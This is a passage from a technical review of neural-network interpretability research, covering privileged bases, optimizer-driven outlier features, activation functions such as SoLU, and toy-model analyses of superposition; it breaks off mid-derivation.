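Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. For the brain scans, it fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. These differences are small, but the original axes did better for all 12 model pairs, and for all 12 models in both brain experiments. They also did better for every group of linguistic properties, though not in every model. However, they did far worse than the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find by optimising for each target.

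Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, had already found consistent axes in networks trained on natural sensory stimuli. These axes agreed across architectures and training objectives, and with the axes of brain systems that handle the same sense. De Varda and colleagues note that the axes of such networks come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do. They suggest that language may require more mixing, because one hidden state has to carry grammar, word meaning and context. A simpler difference is that a language model's residual stream has no activation function of its own.

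Even a small advantage for the original axes is more than the symmetry argument predicts for a residual stream. The advantage also seems to come from training. In a separate comparison of pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point and data order, it was 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and averaged 0.014 by the end.

### Outliers in the residual stream

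Elhage and colleagues had encountered a more extreme version of this problem. Tim Dettmers had reported that, in large transformers, a few residual-stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the stream had no special axes, a large feature would be spread over all the coordinates instead of standing out in one.

To measure this, they took the state of the stream at one token, with coordinates *h*₁ to *h*_d and mean *μ*, and computed the kurtosis across the coordinates:

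kurtosis = average of (*h*ᵢ − *μ*)⁴ / [average of (*h*ᵢ − *μ*)²]².

In a space with many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction behave approximately like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, up to scale. The same is true of a sum of such directions, so if every feature has a random direction, the kurtosis across coordinates should be about 3. If one coordinate is much larger than all the others, the kurtosis is close to *d*, the number of dimensions. A value well above 3 shows that the axes are special, but they could also be special when the value is 3, because the features' own activations might be Gaussian.

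In a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had outliers, and the kurtosis was far above 3. Randomly rotating the same activations reduced the kurtosis to almost exactly 3.

One possible cause of the outliers was layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each block. The standard version subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, so it treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version that uses one scale for all coordinates and doesn't subtract the mean, and the outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

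The other possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a network might lose less precision by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when the researchers rotated every matrix in the trained model, the loss barely changed. They also trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at every point where a block reads or writes. Both learned as well as the original, so transformers don't need special axes to work.

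These two models also help explain where the special axes come from. In the model with one shared rotation, the stream's kurtosis was about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the blocks worked in. In the model with a different rotation at every point, only slight traces of them remained. The outliers therefore seem to arise when all the blocks compute in the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues suspected the optimizer, Adam, by process of elimination, but said they had not proved it.

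### How Adam makes axes special

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient and a running average *v* of the gradient's square, and changes the weight in proportion to *m*/(√*v* + *ε*), where *ε* is a tiny constant. A weight with consistently small gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients.

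On Adam's first step, the ratio is close to 1 or −1 whatever the size of the gradient. If two weights have gradient (3, 1), gradient descent moves them along (3, 1) and Adam moves them along (1, 1), ignoring the minus sign that makes the loss go down. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves along (1, 1) in these coordinates, but that step is (1.41, 0) in the original ones, which is a different direction from before. Gradient descent would make the same step in either coordinate system.

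*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compared how Adam and gradient descent respond to a change of basis on a small matrix-fitting problem. Renumbering the axes or flipping their signs changed Adam's path only by rounding error. A general rotation changed Adam's final matrix by about a third of its size. Gradient descent followed the same path in every case.

For language models, the most direct test is to train the same model with both methods. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) did this in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, using a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value. With gradient descent with momentum (an average over recent gradients), it stayed near the Gaussian value throughout training. Adam needed about 16 times fewer steps to reach the same loss, which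 helps explain why large language models aren't usually trained with gradient descent.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in models with 130 million parameters. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70.5 with RMSProp, which rescales each weight's gradient in a similar way. With gradient descent it was 5.0 or 3.2, depending on whether they used momentum. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient at random, computes Adam's averages in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back. This reduced the kurtosis to 3.0 with almost no change in how well the model predicted text.

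But OrthoAdam worked this well only with two other changes. One was a normalization that used a single scale for all coordinates. With a separate scale for each coordinate again, the kurtosis rose to 381. The other change let attention heads attend to nothing. In ordinary attention, a head's weights must add up to 1, and when no token is relevant to the head, most of the weight goes to the first token. With ordinary attention, OrthoAdam cut the kurtosis from 142 to 20 on later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 on the first.

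So Adam is a major cause of the outliers but not the only possible one. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers can arise without separate scales, but separate scales could still be enough to cause them. The effect of attention is harder to explain, because attention doesn't treat the stream's coordinates separately.

### Other optimizers

Optimizers that don't work weight by weight give another way to test the explanation. SOAP applies an Adam-like rule in coordinates that it rotates to suit the gradients. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that SOAP slowed the growth of kurtosis in a 130-million-parameter model trained on code. Raising Adam's *ε* also slowed it, as expected, because a large *ε* makes Adam behave more like gradient descent. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) similarly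 reports that, in image compression models, Adam concentrated outliers while SOAP spread the variance over many directions.

Muon, a newer optimizer, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients into a matrix *M* and steps along an approximation of (*MM*ᵀ)^(−1/2)*M*. Rotating *M* rotates this expression with it, so Muon by itself has no preferred axes. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon. If a Muon-trained model of that size had no special residual axes, that would be strong evidence that Adam causes them.

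In practice the test is imperfect because Muon usually doesn't train every layer. *MuonIO* (2026) notes that standard versions leave out the embedding layer and the output head, and developers typically train embeddings with Adam. Adam can therefore still make some axes of the residual stream special, because the embedding layer writes the first content into it. The one direct comparison of activations, in *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), is inconclusive. Across eight benchmarks, models fine-tuned with Muon had lower kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already has its axes, so the comparison is weak evidence about how they arose.

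Outliers also differ from features that line up with axes, because a coordinate that is large on every input doesn't detect anything in particular. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates have outliers on every input, and concluded that these coordinates are by-products of the optimizer with no meaning of their own. Trained models may still depend on them. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few outlier dimensions, which contain less than 0.0001 percent of a model's parameters, significantly disrupted the model.

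The small alignment that de Varda and colleagues found with linguistic properties is more relevant to polysemanticity, and they suggest how Adam might produce it. An MLP's activation function makes its neurons special axes. Adam separately scales the updates to each weight that carries the neurons' output to the residual stream. If a residual stream coordinate gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it may respond to the same things they do. De Varda and colleagues have not tested this explanation.

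### Undoing a rotation

A change of axes can undo a rotation, but not superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives a formal criterion for telling them apart. Let the *n* feature directions be the columns of a matrix *W* with *m* rows, one for each dimension of the layer. The layer is in superposition if *WᵀW*, the table of inner products between features, has no inverse. This is always the case when *n* is greater than *m*, because the table has *n* rows but a rank of at most *m*. Rotation therefore predicts that at most *m* directions are needed to separate all the features in a layer, while superposition predicts that more than *m* are needed.

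A comparison with random rotations, such as that of Bau and colleagues, can't settle this. It shows that the neuron axes are better than most, but a much better set might still exist. De Varda and colleagues searched for better sets and found that a single rotation for all 16 of their linguistic tasks worked as well as a separate rotation for each. The properties in those tasks therefore don't need conflicting axes. But there are only about two dozen of these properties, and the models' residual streams have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so the properties could easily fit on separate axes even if the streams represent far more features than they have dimensions.

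A real test needs more features than the layer has dimensions, and nobody has a list of that many to start from. Dictionary learning tries to find the features and their directions together, and can use more directions than there are dimensions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a small transformer.

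## What changing the activation function does

Researchers can change a network's activation function and see whether its neurons stop mixing features. If neurons mix features only because of an unlucky choice of architecture, a better function should remove the mixing without making the network worse at its task. If a layer mixes features because it has too few neurons for them, a function that prevents mixing should hurt performance.

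### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, ran this experiment on language models with up to 50 billion parameters. They started from GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use. GELU multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that input alone. Their replacement, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, multiplies it by a number that depends on every neuron in the layer:

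SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · exp(*x*ᵢ) / [exp(*x*₁) + exp(*x*₂) + … + exp(*x*_m)]

The fraction is the softmax of *x*. The fractions for a layer's neurons always add up to 1, so one neuron can only gain at the expense of others. Because the exponential grows so fast, a neuron with input 4 gets about 20 times the share of a neuron with input 1. In a layer of four neurons, this has the following effect:

| Input | Output of SoLU |
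|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The first and last input vectors have the same length, so they could represent the same feature at the same strength, with the first placing it on one neuron and the last spreading it over four. SoLU keeps about 95 percent of the first vector's length but only 25 percent of the last's. This should push training toward putting a feature on a single neuron.

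With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the performance drop was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalization after SoLU, which removed the drop. At every size they tried, the SoLU model did as well as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large.

### How raters judged the neurons

Three of the researchers rated neurons from SoLU models and ordinary models of five sizes, taking 60 neurons from each model. They saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes looking for a pattern in about 20 text excerpts with the active tokens highlighted. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

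In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33 to 42 percent. With 60 neurons evaluated per model, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain shrank, but they suggest that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

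They also rated a 16-layer model that had the extra normalization but kept the ordinary activation function. Its score was about halfway between those of the other two models, so the normalization may account for a good part of the improvement.

SoLU seemed to help most in the first MLP layers, where the researchers had previously made almost no progress. With SoLU, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, they found a neuron that responded to base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of more base64, which fits that description.

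The ratings cover only strong activations, and in a note added later the researchers say they have become more pessimistic about this measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations.

### Features hidden in weak activations

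The normalization that restored performance can also undo SoLU's effect on features spread across many neurons. It divides the layer's output by a measure of its overall size, so multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change the result. If SoLU shrinks a spread-out feature and nothing else in the layer is strongly active, the normalization enlarges it again.

The softmax denominator is the same for every neuron in the layer, so the normalization that follows cancels it. A SoLU model therefore computes exactly the same thing as a model that applies *x* · exp(*x*) to each neuron separately and then normalizes. This function still amplifies large inputs far more than small ones, which favours features on single neurons. But the competition that softmax creates between neurons changes only the activations before the normalization, which are the ones the raters judged.

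Elhage and colleagues suspect that the layer holds two kinds of features. Some lie along single neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Others are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no feature of the first kind is active. To check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. Among examples that activated the neuron weakly, unrelated ones were much more common after the normalization than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but he thought the difference was too striking to be due to bias.

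A SoLU model may therefore be harder to understand than an ordinary model in one respect, because someone who looks only at the clean activations could miss the second tier.

The experiment supports superposition as a cause, though only indirectly. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered once the normalization could bring them back, as one would expect if the model needs more features than it has neurons. But the normalization may also have helped by making the network easier to train. SoLU makes many activations very small, which can make training harder, and the researchers originally added the normalization to fix problems of this kind. They now think restoring hidden features explains at least part of the recovery, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

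Architecture evidently also affects how polysemantic a neuron looks, at least at its strongest activations. Two models of the same size, with almost the same loss, differed greatly in how many of their neurons seemed to respond to a single feature, so the data and the number of neurons can't be the only factors.

### ReLU, GELU and quadratic activations

SoLU was built to produce clean neurons, and more ordinary activation functions differ much less from one another. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) compared ReLU, GELU and a quadratic function, which squares its input, in two toy models with known features. One was the model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses feature values into fewer dimensions and then recovers them. The other had to compute a function of the features. In its quadratic version, it had only three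 neurons to compute a weighted sum of the squares of six features. The researchers changed this target to match each activation function.

They varied how rare the features were and how much one feature mattered relative to the others. For each setting, they measured that feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension the layer gives it.

The general pattern was the same for all three functions. When features were common, each one got either a whole dimension or none, with a sharp switch between the two. When features were rare, they shared dimensions over a range of importance. The values of rare features have high kurtosis, and for the quadratic function, the researchers proved that sharing never helps if the kurtosis is 3 or less.

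Other details differed, mainly between the two models. In the compression model, a feature often had a capacity of almost exactly one half, probably because two features shared one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. When this model had to fit six features into three dimensions, even a feature far more important than the rest shared dimensions with others. In the computing model, capacity changed smoothly from 0 to 1, and the features that shared dimensions overlapped with many others. Scherlis and colleagues note that some of these details may also depend on the activation function.

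The comparison shows that superposition occurs with all three activation functions, but it can't show whether one aligns features with neurons better than another. Capacity depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, so rotating all the directions together can change their alignment with neurons without changing capacity.

In networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, many neurons' responses rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers change. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that these waves followed the same mathematical relation almost perfectly in networks with ReLU, GELU, quadratic and SiLU activations (SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU). Only tanh, which squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1, gave clearly worse results when the researchers tried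 to extract the algorithm.

Other parts of a layer's design may matter more than which of these functions it uses. A gated layer, common in recent language models, multiplies each neuron's activation by a second weighted sum of the inputs. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) studied small transformers with gated layers on a similar arithmetic task, and scored how strongly responses concentrated on particular wave frequencies. Single neurons scored 0.17, but the direction along which the layer's activations varied most scored 0.48 with SiLU and 0.49 with GELU. So the layer's clean structure lay along directions rotated away from the neurons, even though the activation function gave the layer a privileged basis.

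### Functions with different axes, or none

All the functions in these comparisons act along the neuron axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tests whether this is what draws a network's representations towards neurons. Bird trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, with tanh acting along other directions that he chose. He used gradient descent with momentum and no normalization, so that nothing else would single out any axes. He measured a layer that came before any activation function, so the results could not simply reflect the function pushing its own outputs towards certain directions.

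Bird swept a cone through the planes between pairs of chosen directions and measured, at each angle, the share of images for which the layer's state fell inside the cone. Before training, the share was low at every angle. After training, it rose and fell regularly, usually with peaks at the chosen directions. This pattern disappeared when he repeated the sweep on one trained network using the neuron axes or random directions instead.

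He also found directions that seemed meaningful. Along one of them, ships and aeroplanes had strongly negative values while frogs and horses had positive ones, which he interpreted as a contrast between sky and water on one side and woodland on the other. But he picked these examples by hand, and some other directions showed no such differences between kinds of image.

A second paper removed the special axes altogether. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird compared ordinary tanh with a version that depends only on the length of the state, ‖*x*‖, and leaves its direction alone:

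*f*(*x*) = tanh(‖*x*‖) · *x*/‖*x*‖

Ordinary tanh maps the state (3, 1) to (1.00, 0.76), which points much closer to the diagonal. The new version maps it to (0.95, 0.32), which points in the same direction as the original state. The two functions are identical along the neuron axes.

Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on small colour photographs. With ordinary tanh, the states of an 18-neuron layer gathered during training into narrow beams, mostly along the neuron axes or the diagonals between them. With the new version, they stayed spread out. He got a similar contrast with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Some deeper networks without special axes also formed clusters, but these mostly didn't line up with the neurons.

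Bird compared density plots by eye and had no statistical test for the patterns. His plots can also show slight concentrations along the axes when the data is purely random, though these are much weaker than the ones he saw with ordinary tanh. Both papers study only small autoencoders, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to transformers, which have several other components that might single out axes.

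Even if the results carry over, a beam of images is different from a monosemantic neuron. A beam along a diagonal activates two neurons, and a beam along an axis could contain both cats and cars. Bird's experiments show that the activation function influences which directions a network uses, but they provide much less evidence about how many features end up on each direction.

Neurons may not need an activation function to specialise. Robinson (2025) found specialised neurons in some vision models but not others, and the presence of a nonlinear activation function in a layer did not explain the difference. In some vision transformers with no activation function on their layer outputs, the neurons were about as specialised as the layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. One possible reason is the optimizer, since Adam can favour particular axes by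 itself.

### When an energy cost separates features

Special axes alone don't determine whether training will put one feature on each neuron. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when it should in a simple network inspired by the brain. Each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the bias. Activations can't be negative, just as a brain cell can't fire a negative number of times. A linear readout must also recover every feature exactly. Of the networks that meet these requirements, the best one minimizes the sum of its energy (the average sum of squared activations) and a penalty on squared weights.

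The simplest case has two features, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that average zero and are uncorrelated. The network can give each feature its own neuron, or it can rotate them by 45 degrees, so that one neuron carries 0.71*s*₁ + 0.71*s*₂ and the other 0.71*s*₁ − 0.71*s*₂. Both options preserve all the information and have the same weight penalty.

Each neuron also needs a bias just large enough to keep its activation from going negative. Since the features average zero, a neuron's energy is its variance plus its bias squared. Rotation doesn't change the total variance, so the option with the smaller biases uses less energy.

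Suppose first that the features take all four combinations of 1 and −1 equally often. Their total variance is 2. With separate neurons, each bias is 1, and the energy is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. With rotated neurons, the first neuron reaches −1.41 when both features are −1, so it needs a bias of 1.41. The second neuron needs the same bias, and the energy is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

Now suppose only one feature is nonzero at a time. The total variance is 1. Separate neurons still need biases of 1 because each feature can drop to −1, so their energy is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. But a rotated neuron never falls below −0.71, so its squared bias is only 0.5, and the energy of the two rotated neurons is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

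| Values of (*s*₁, *s*₂), equally often | Energy, separate neurons | Energy, rotated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

The network has enough neurons in both cases, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain why it does better to mix the features in the second. The cases differ in whether the features can reach their extreme values together. The mixing depends just as much on the architecture. If activations could be negative, no neuron would need a bias, and neither option would have an advantage on either dataset.

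Dorrell and colleagues prove a general version for any number of features, provided there are more neurons than features. Shift each feature so that it averages zero, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best network then has at most one feature per neuron exactly when, for every way of mixing features with weights *w*ⱼ,

(lowest value of Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ *w*ⱼ*w*ₖ · average(*s*ⱼ*s*ₖ) > Σⱼ (*w*ⱼ · lowest value of *s*ⱼ)².

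The first term is the squared bias that a mixed neuron would need, the second accounts for correlations, and the right-hand side is the penalty for the separate biases. With both weights equal to 1, the first dataset gives 4 > 2 and passes. The second gives 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so it fails. One failure is enough to make some mixing worthwhile. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best network from separate to mixed neurons.

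This sensitivity to single points comes partly from requiring perfect recovery, which makes a very rare combination count as much as a common one. With some error allowed, the network ignored combinations that almost never occurred.

The condition also suggests that this mechanism is more likely to mix graded quantities that vary in both directions, and whose extremes don't coincide, than features that are simply absent or present, as dog noses and many of the other features in earlier examples are. Suppose each of two such features is 0 when absent and 1 when present. A neuron that holds their sum then has an average squared activation equal to the combined average for two separate neurons, plus twice the probability that both features are present, so putting them on one neuron never saves energy.

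The theory covers only linear networks, but ReLU networks showed similar behavior. In one test, a network was given an image with a single lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. The hidden neurons specialized in one answer or the other when the network had non-negative activations and penalties on activity and weights, but not without these constraints. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers from the training data made neurons mix the answers much more than correlating the answers while keeping every extreme combination.

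The theory also fits two neuroscience results that seem to conflict. In one experiment, brain cells that track an animal's position still encoded only position when rewards appeared. In another, where rewards stayed in fixed places, similar cells began to respond to both position and reward. Fixing the rewards ruled out some combinations of position and reward. In simulations by Dorrell and colleagues, separate neurons represented position and reward until every room had fixed rewards.

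The result is harder to apply to language models. Their training commonly penalises large weights but not usually large activations, and in the two-feature example, one arrangement had a lower penalty than the other only because of its activations. GELU and SiLU also let activations go slightly negative. In such a model, any pressure to separate features would have to come mainly from what later layers must compute.

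## Many sparse features competing for few dimensions

The explanation based on data statistics starts from a shortage of dimensions. A layer can represent a few features accurately and drop the rest, or represent more of them along overlapping directions, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues built the basic model in *Toy Models of Superposition* to find out when training produces each outcome.

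### The reconstruction model

The input is a list *x* of *n* feature values. Each feature is active with probability *p*, in which case its value is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is 0. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction *w*ᵢ of feature *i* in the hidden layer. The same matrix appears in both steps, so the network reads each feature along the direction it used to write it. Training minimises the average of the weighted squared error

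Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²,

where the importance *I*ᵢ stands for how much feature *i* would matter to a real network's task. To a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, for example, floppy ears matter a great deal.

The results depend strongly on how rare the features are. A two-dimensional network trained on five features of differing importance that were always active represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated the basic results.

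### Benefit and interference

Before the final ReLU, the network's estimate of feature *i* is

‖*w*ᵢ‖²*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)*x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ.

The first term is the feature itself, at full strength if its direction *w*ᵢ has length 1. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with *w*ᵢ.

Suppose we remove the ReLU, so that the whole network is linear. Adapting earlier work on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues show that the loss then has two competing parts:

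loss ∼ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ‖*w*ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

They call the first part feature benefit, because it shrinks as the network represents more features. The second part is the cost of interference. In a linear network, the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs the interference it causes. With two equally important features and one dimension, the directions are just two numbers, *a* and *c*, and the loss simplifies to

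(1 − *a*²)² + (1 − *c*²)² + 2*a*²*c*² = 1 + (1 − *a*² − *c*²)².

This can't fall below 1, and giving the whole dimension to one feature (*a* = 1, *c* = 0) reaches that minimum. Splitting the dimension can at best match it, and is worse if one feature is even slightly more important. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because it scales both parts of the loss equally.

The ReLU changes this by removing negative interference. If only feature *i* is active, with value 1, the loss becomes

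*I*ᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖*w*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)².

If two directions have a negative inner product, each feature pushes the estimate of the other below zero. The ReLU then sets that estimate to zero, which is correct when the other feature is inactive. In the one-dimensional example, *a* = 1 and *c* = −1 would give an error of 2 in the linear network, but with the ReLU they give no error as long as the features are never active together.

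A negative bias also removes interference from small positive overlaps. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with an inner product of 0.31, so a bias of about −0.31 would remove the interference between them. However, the bias also lowers the estimates of features that are present, and the trained networks partly compensated by making the directions longer.

The ReLU helps much less when several features are active at once, because interference also distorts the estimates of features that are present, and small positive contributions can add up until they exceed the bias. The rarity of features matters because it makes such inputs uncommon.

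### How many features can share

Two mathematical results make it plausible that features could share dimensions on a large scale. The first is that a space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles, within any fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with *m*. The second, from a branch of signal processing called compressed sensing, is that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter list of weighted sums if most of the original numbers are zero.

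The first result alone overstates how many features can fit, because directions that barely overlap in pairs can still interfere badly when many are active together. Compressed sensing shows that recovering up to *s* active features out of *n* needs a width of at least a constant times *s* log(*n*/*s*). When each feature is active with probability *p*, *s* is roughly *pn*, and the limit is at most about 1/(*p* log(1/*p*)) features per dimension, up to a constant factor. That is around 22 for features active 1 percent of the time and 145 for features active 0.1 percent of the time. So for a given rarity, the number of features that can fit grows only in proportion to the width, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

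A neural network layer is also a weaker decoder than compressed sensing methods, which solve a separate optimization problem for every input. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that must recover every allowed combination of active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as the square of *s*.

Real features may be rare enough for this to matter. Language models contain information about little-known people, including several of the *Toy Models* researchers, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

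### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest version of the problem, which can be worked out by hand, two equally important features have to share one dimension, and each is active with probability *p*.

Suppose the network gives the dimension to the first feature and drops the second. The first feature costs nothing. The best the network can do for the second is to output its average value, so the loss is that feature's variance. An active feature has an average value of 1/2 and an average square of 1/3. Over all inputs these become *p*/2 and *p*/3, and the variance is

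*p*/3 − (*p*/2)² = *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

Now suppose the network stores the features as opposites, with directions 1 and −1 and zero bias. The hidden value is *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, which happens with probability *p*², the output for the stronger feature is too low by the value of the weaker one, and the output for the weaker feature is zero. Both errors therefore equal the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. The loss is

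*p*² × (1/6 + 1/6) = *p*²/3.

Sharing is better when *p*²/3 is less than *p*/3 − *p*²/4, which means when *p* is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Probability *p* that a feature is active | Loss, one feature dropped | Loss, stored as opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

If each feature appears with a small probability *p*, dropping a feature causes about 1/*p* times as much error on average as having it share a dimension with another. This is because a dropped feature causes an error whenever it appears, while sharing causes an error only when both features appear.

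The gain depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that when features are either on or off, the best linear readout of the same hidden value recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A researcher who looked for a stored feature with a linear probe could wrongly conclude that the layer barely represents it.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind found a third option when he solved this case exactly for a network without biases, in a comment published with the paper. Both features get the same weight, about 0.71, so the hidden value is proportional to their sum and each output is their average. This happens when both features are common and important. When they are equally important, the loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as from dropping one feature and outputting its average. A network without biases can't output that average, so merging is its best solution for common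 features. The single hidden coordinate then responds to two unrelated features, but later layers can't separate them. The mixing here comes from a shortage of dimensions, not from rarity.

### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues mapped the same case by training ten networks at each of many settings. They varied the probability that a feature was active from 1 down to 0.01, and the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The second feature is absent in one region of the map, shares the dimension in another, and has it to itself in the third. They call the map a phase diagram, after the charts in physics that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

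When features are common, the more important one takes the whole dimension, and the outcome flips as the second feature overtakes the first. As features become rarer, a region of sharing opens up between the other two and widens. The formulas above give its approximate shape. If the less important feature matters *r* times as much as the other, storing the two as opposites is better than dropping it when

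*p* < 4*r*/(2 + 5*r*).

With *r* = 1 this gives 4/7 again. With *r* = 0.1, the features have to be active less than 16 percent of the time. Storing the second feature is worthwhile once both features are rare enough, however unimportant the second one is.

The change between regions is abrupt in this calculation because the arrangement with the lowest loss switches at the boundary, and the arrangements have quite different weights. Trained networks also showed sharp boundaries, though McGrath's exact solution indicates some transitions are smooth. Shi and colleagues add that the trained diagram shows which solutions training reached, while the theoretical one compares only a few hand-picked candidates, so neither proves what the best solution is at every point.

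More features allow more varied arrangements. When Elhage and colleagues put five equally important features into two dimensions, each active 5 percent of the time, the best arrangement was a regular pentagon. As one feature became rarer, the others moved into some of its space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it, and the remaining four features formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Rare features therefore interfere less, but a feature much rarer than its competitors may not be worth storing.

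### Dividing up capacity

Scherlis and colleagues turned the competition between features into a budgeting problem. The capacity of feature *i*, the fraction of a dimension it receives, is

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two equally long opposite directions give 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each, and the five directions of a pentagon have 2/5 each. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its width *m*.

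If a network could lower its loss by moving a little capacity from one feature to another, its current allocation isn't optimal. At the optimum, therefore, a little extra capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has a fractional share of a dimension. A feature for which extra capacity always reduces the loss by more than that gets a full dimension, and one for which it always reduces the loss by less gets none.

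If each additional unit of capacity given to a feature is worth less than the last, the network should spread its capacity over several features, giving each a fractional share. If each unit is worth more than the last, the network should fully represent one feature before starting on another, and no features will share dimensions.

To calculate the returns, Scherlis and colleagues used the network with quadratic neurons described earlier, which has to compute a weighted sum of squares, *v*₁*x*₁² + *v*₂*x*₂² + …. Here *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis *k*, and the expected loss is

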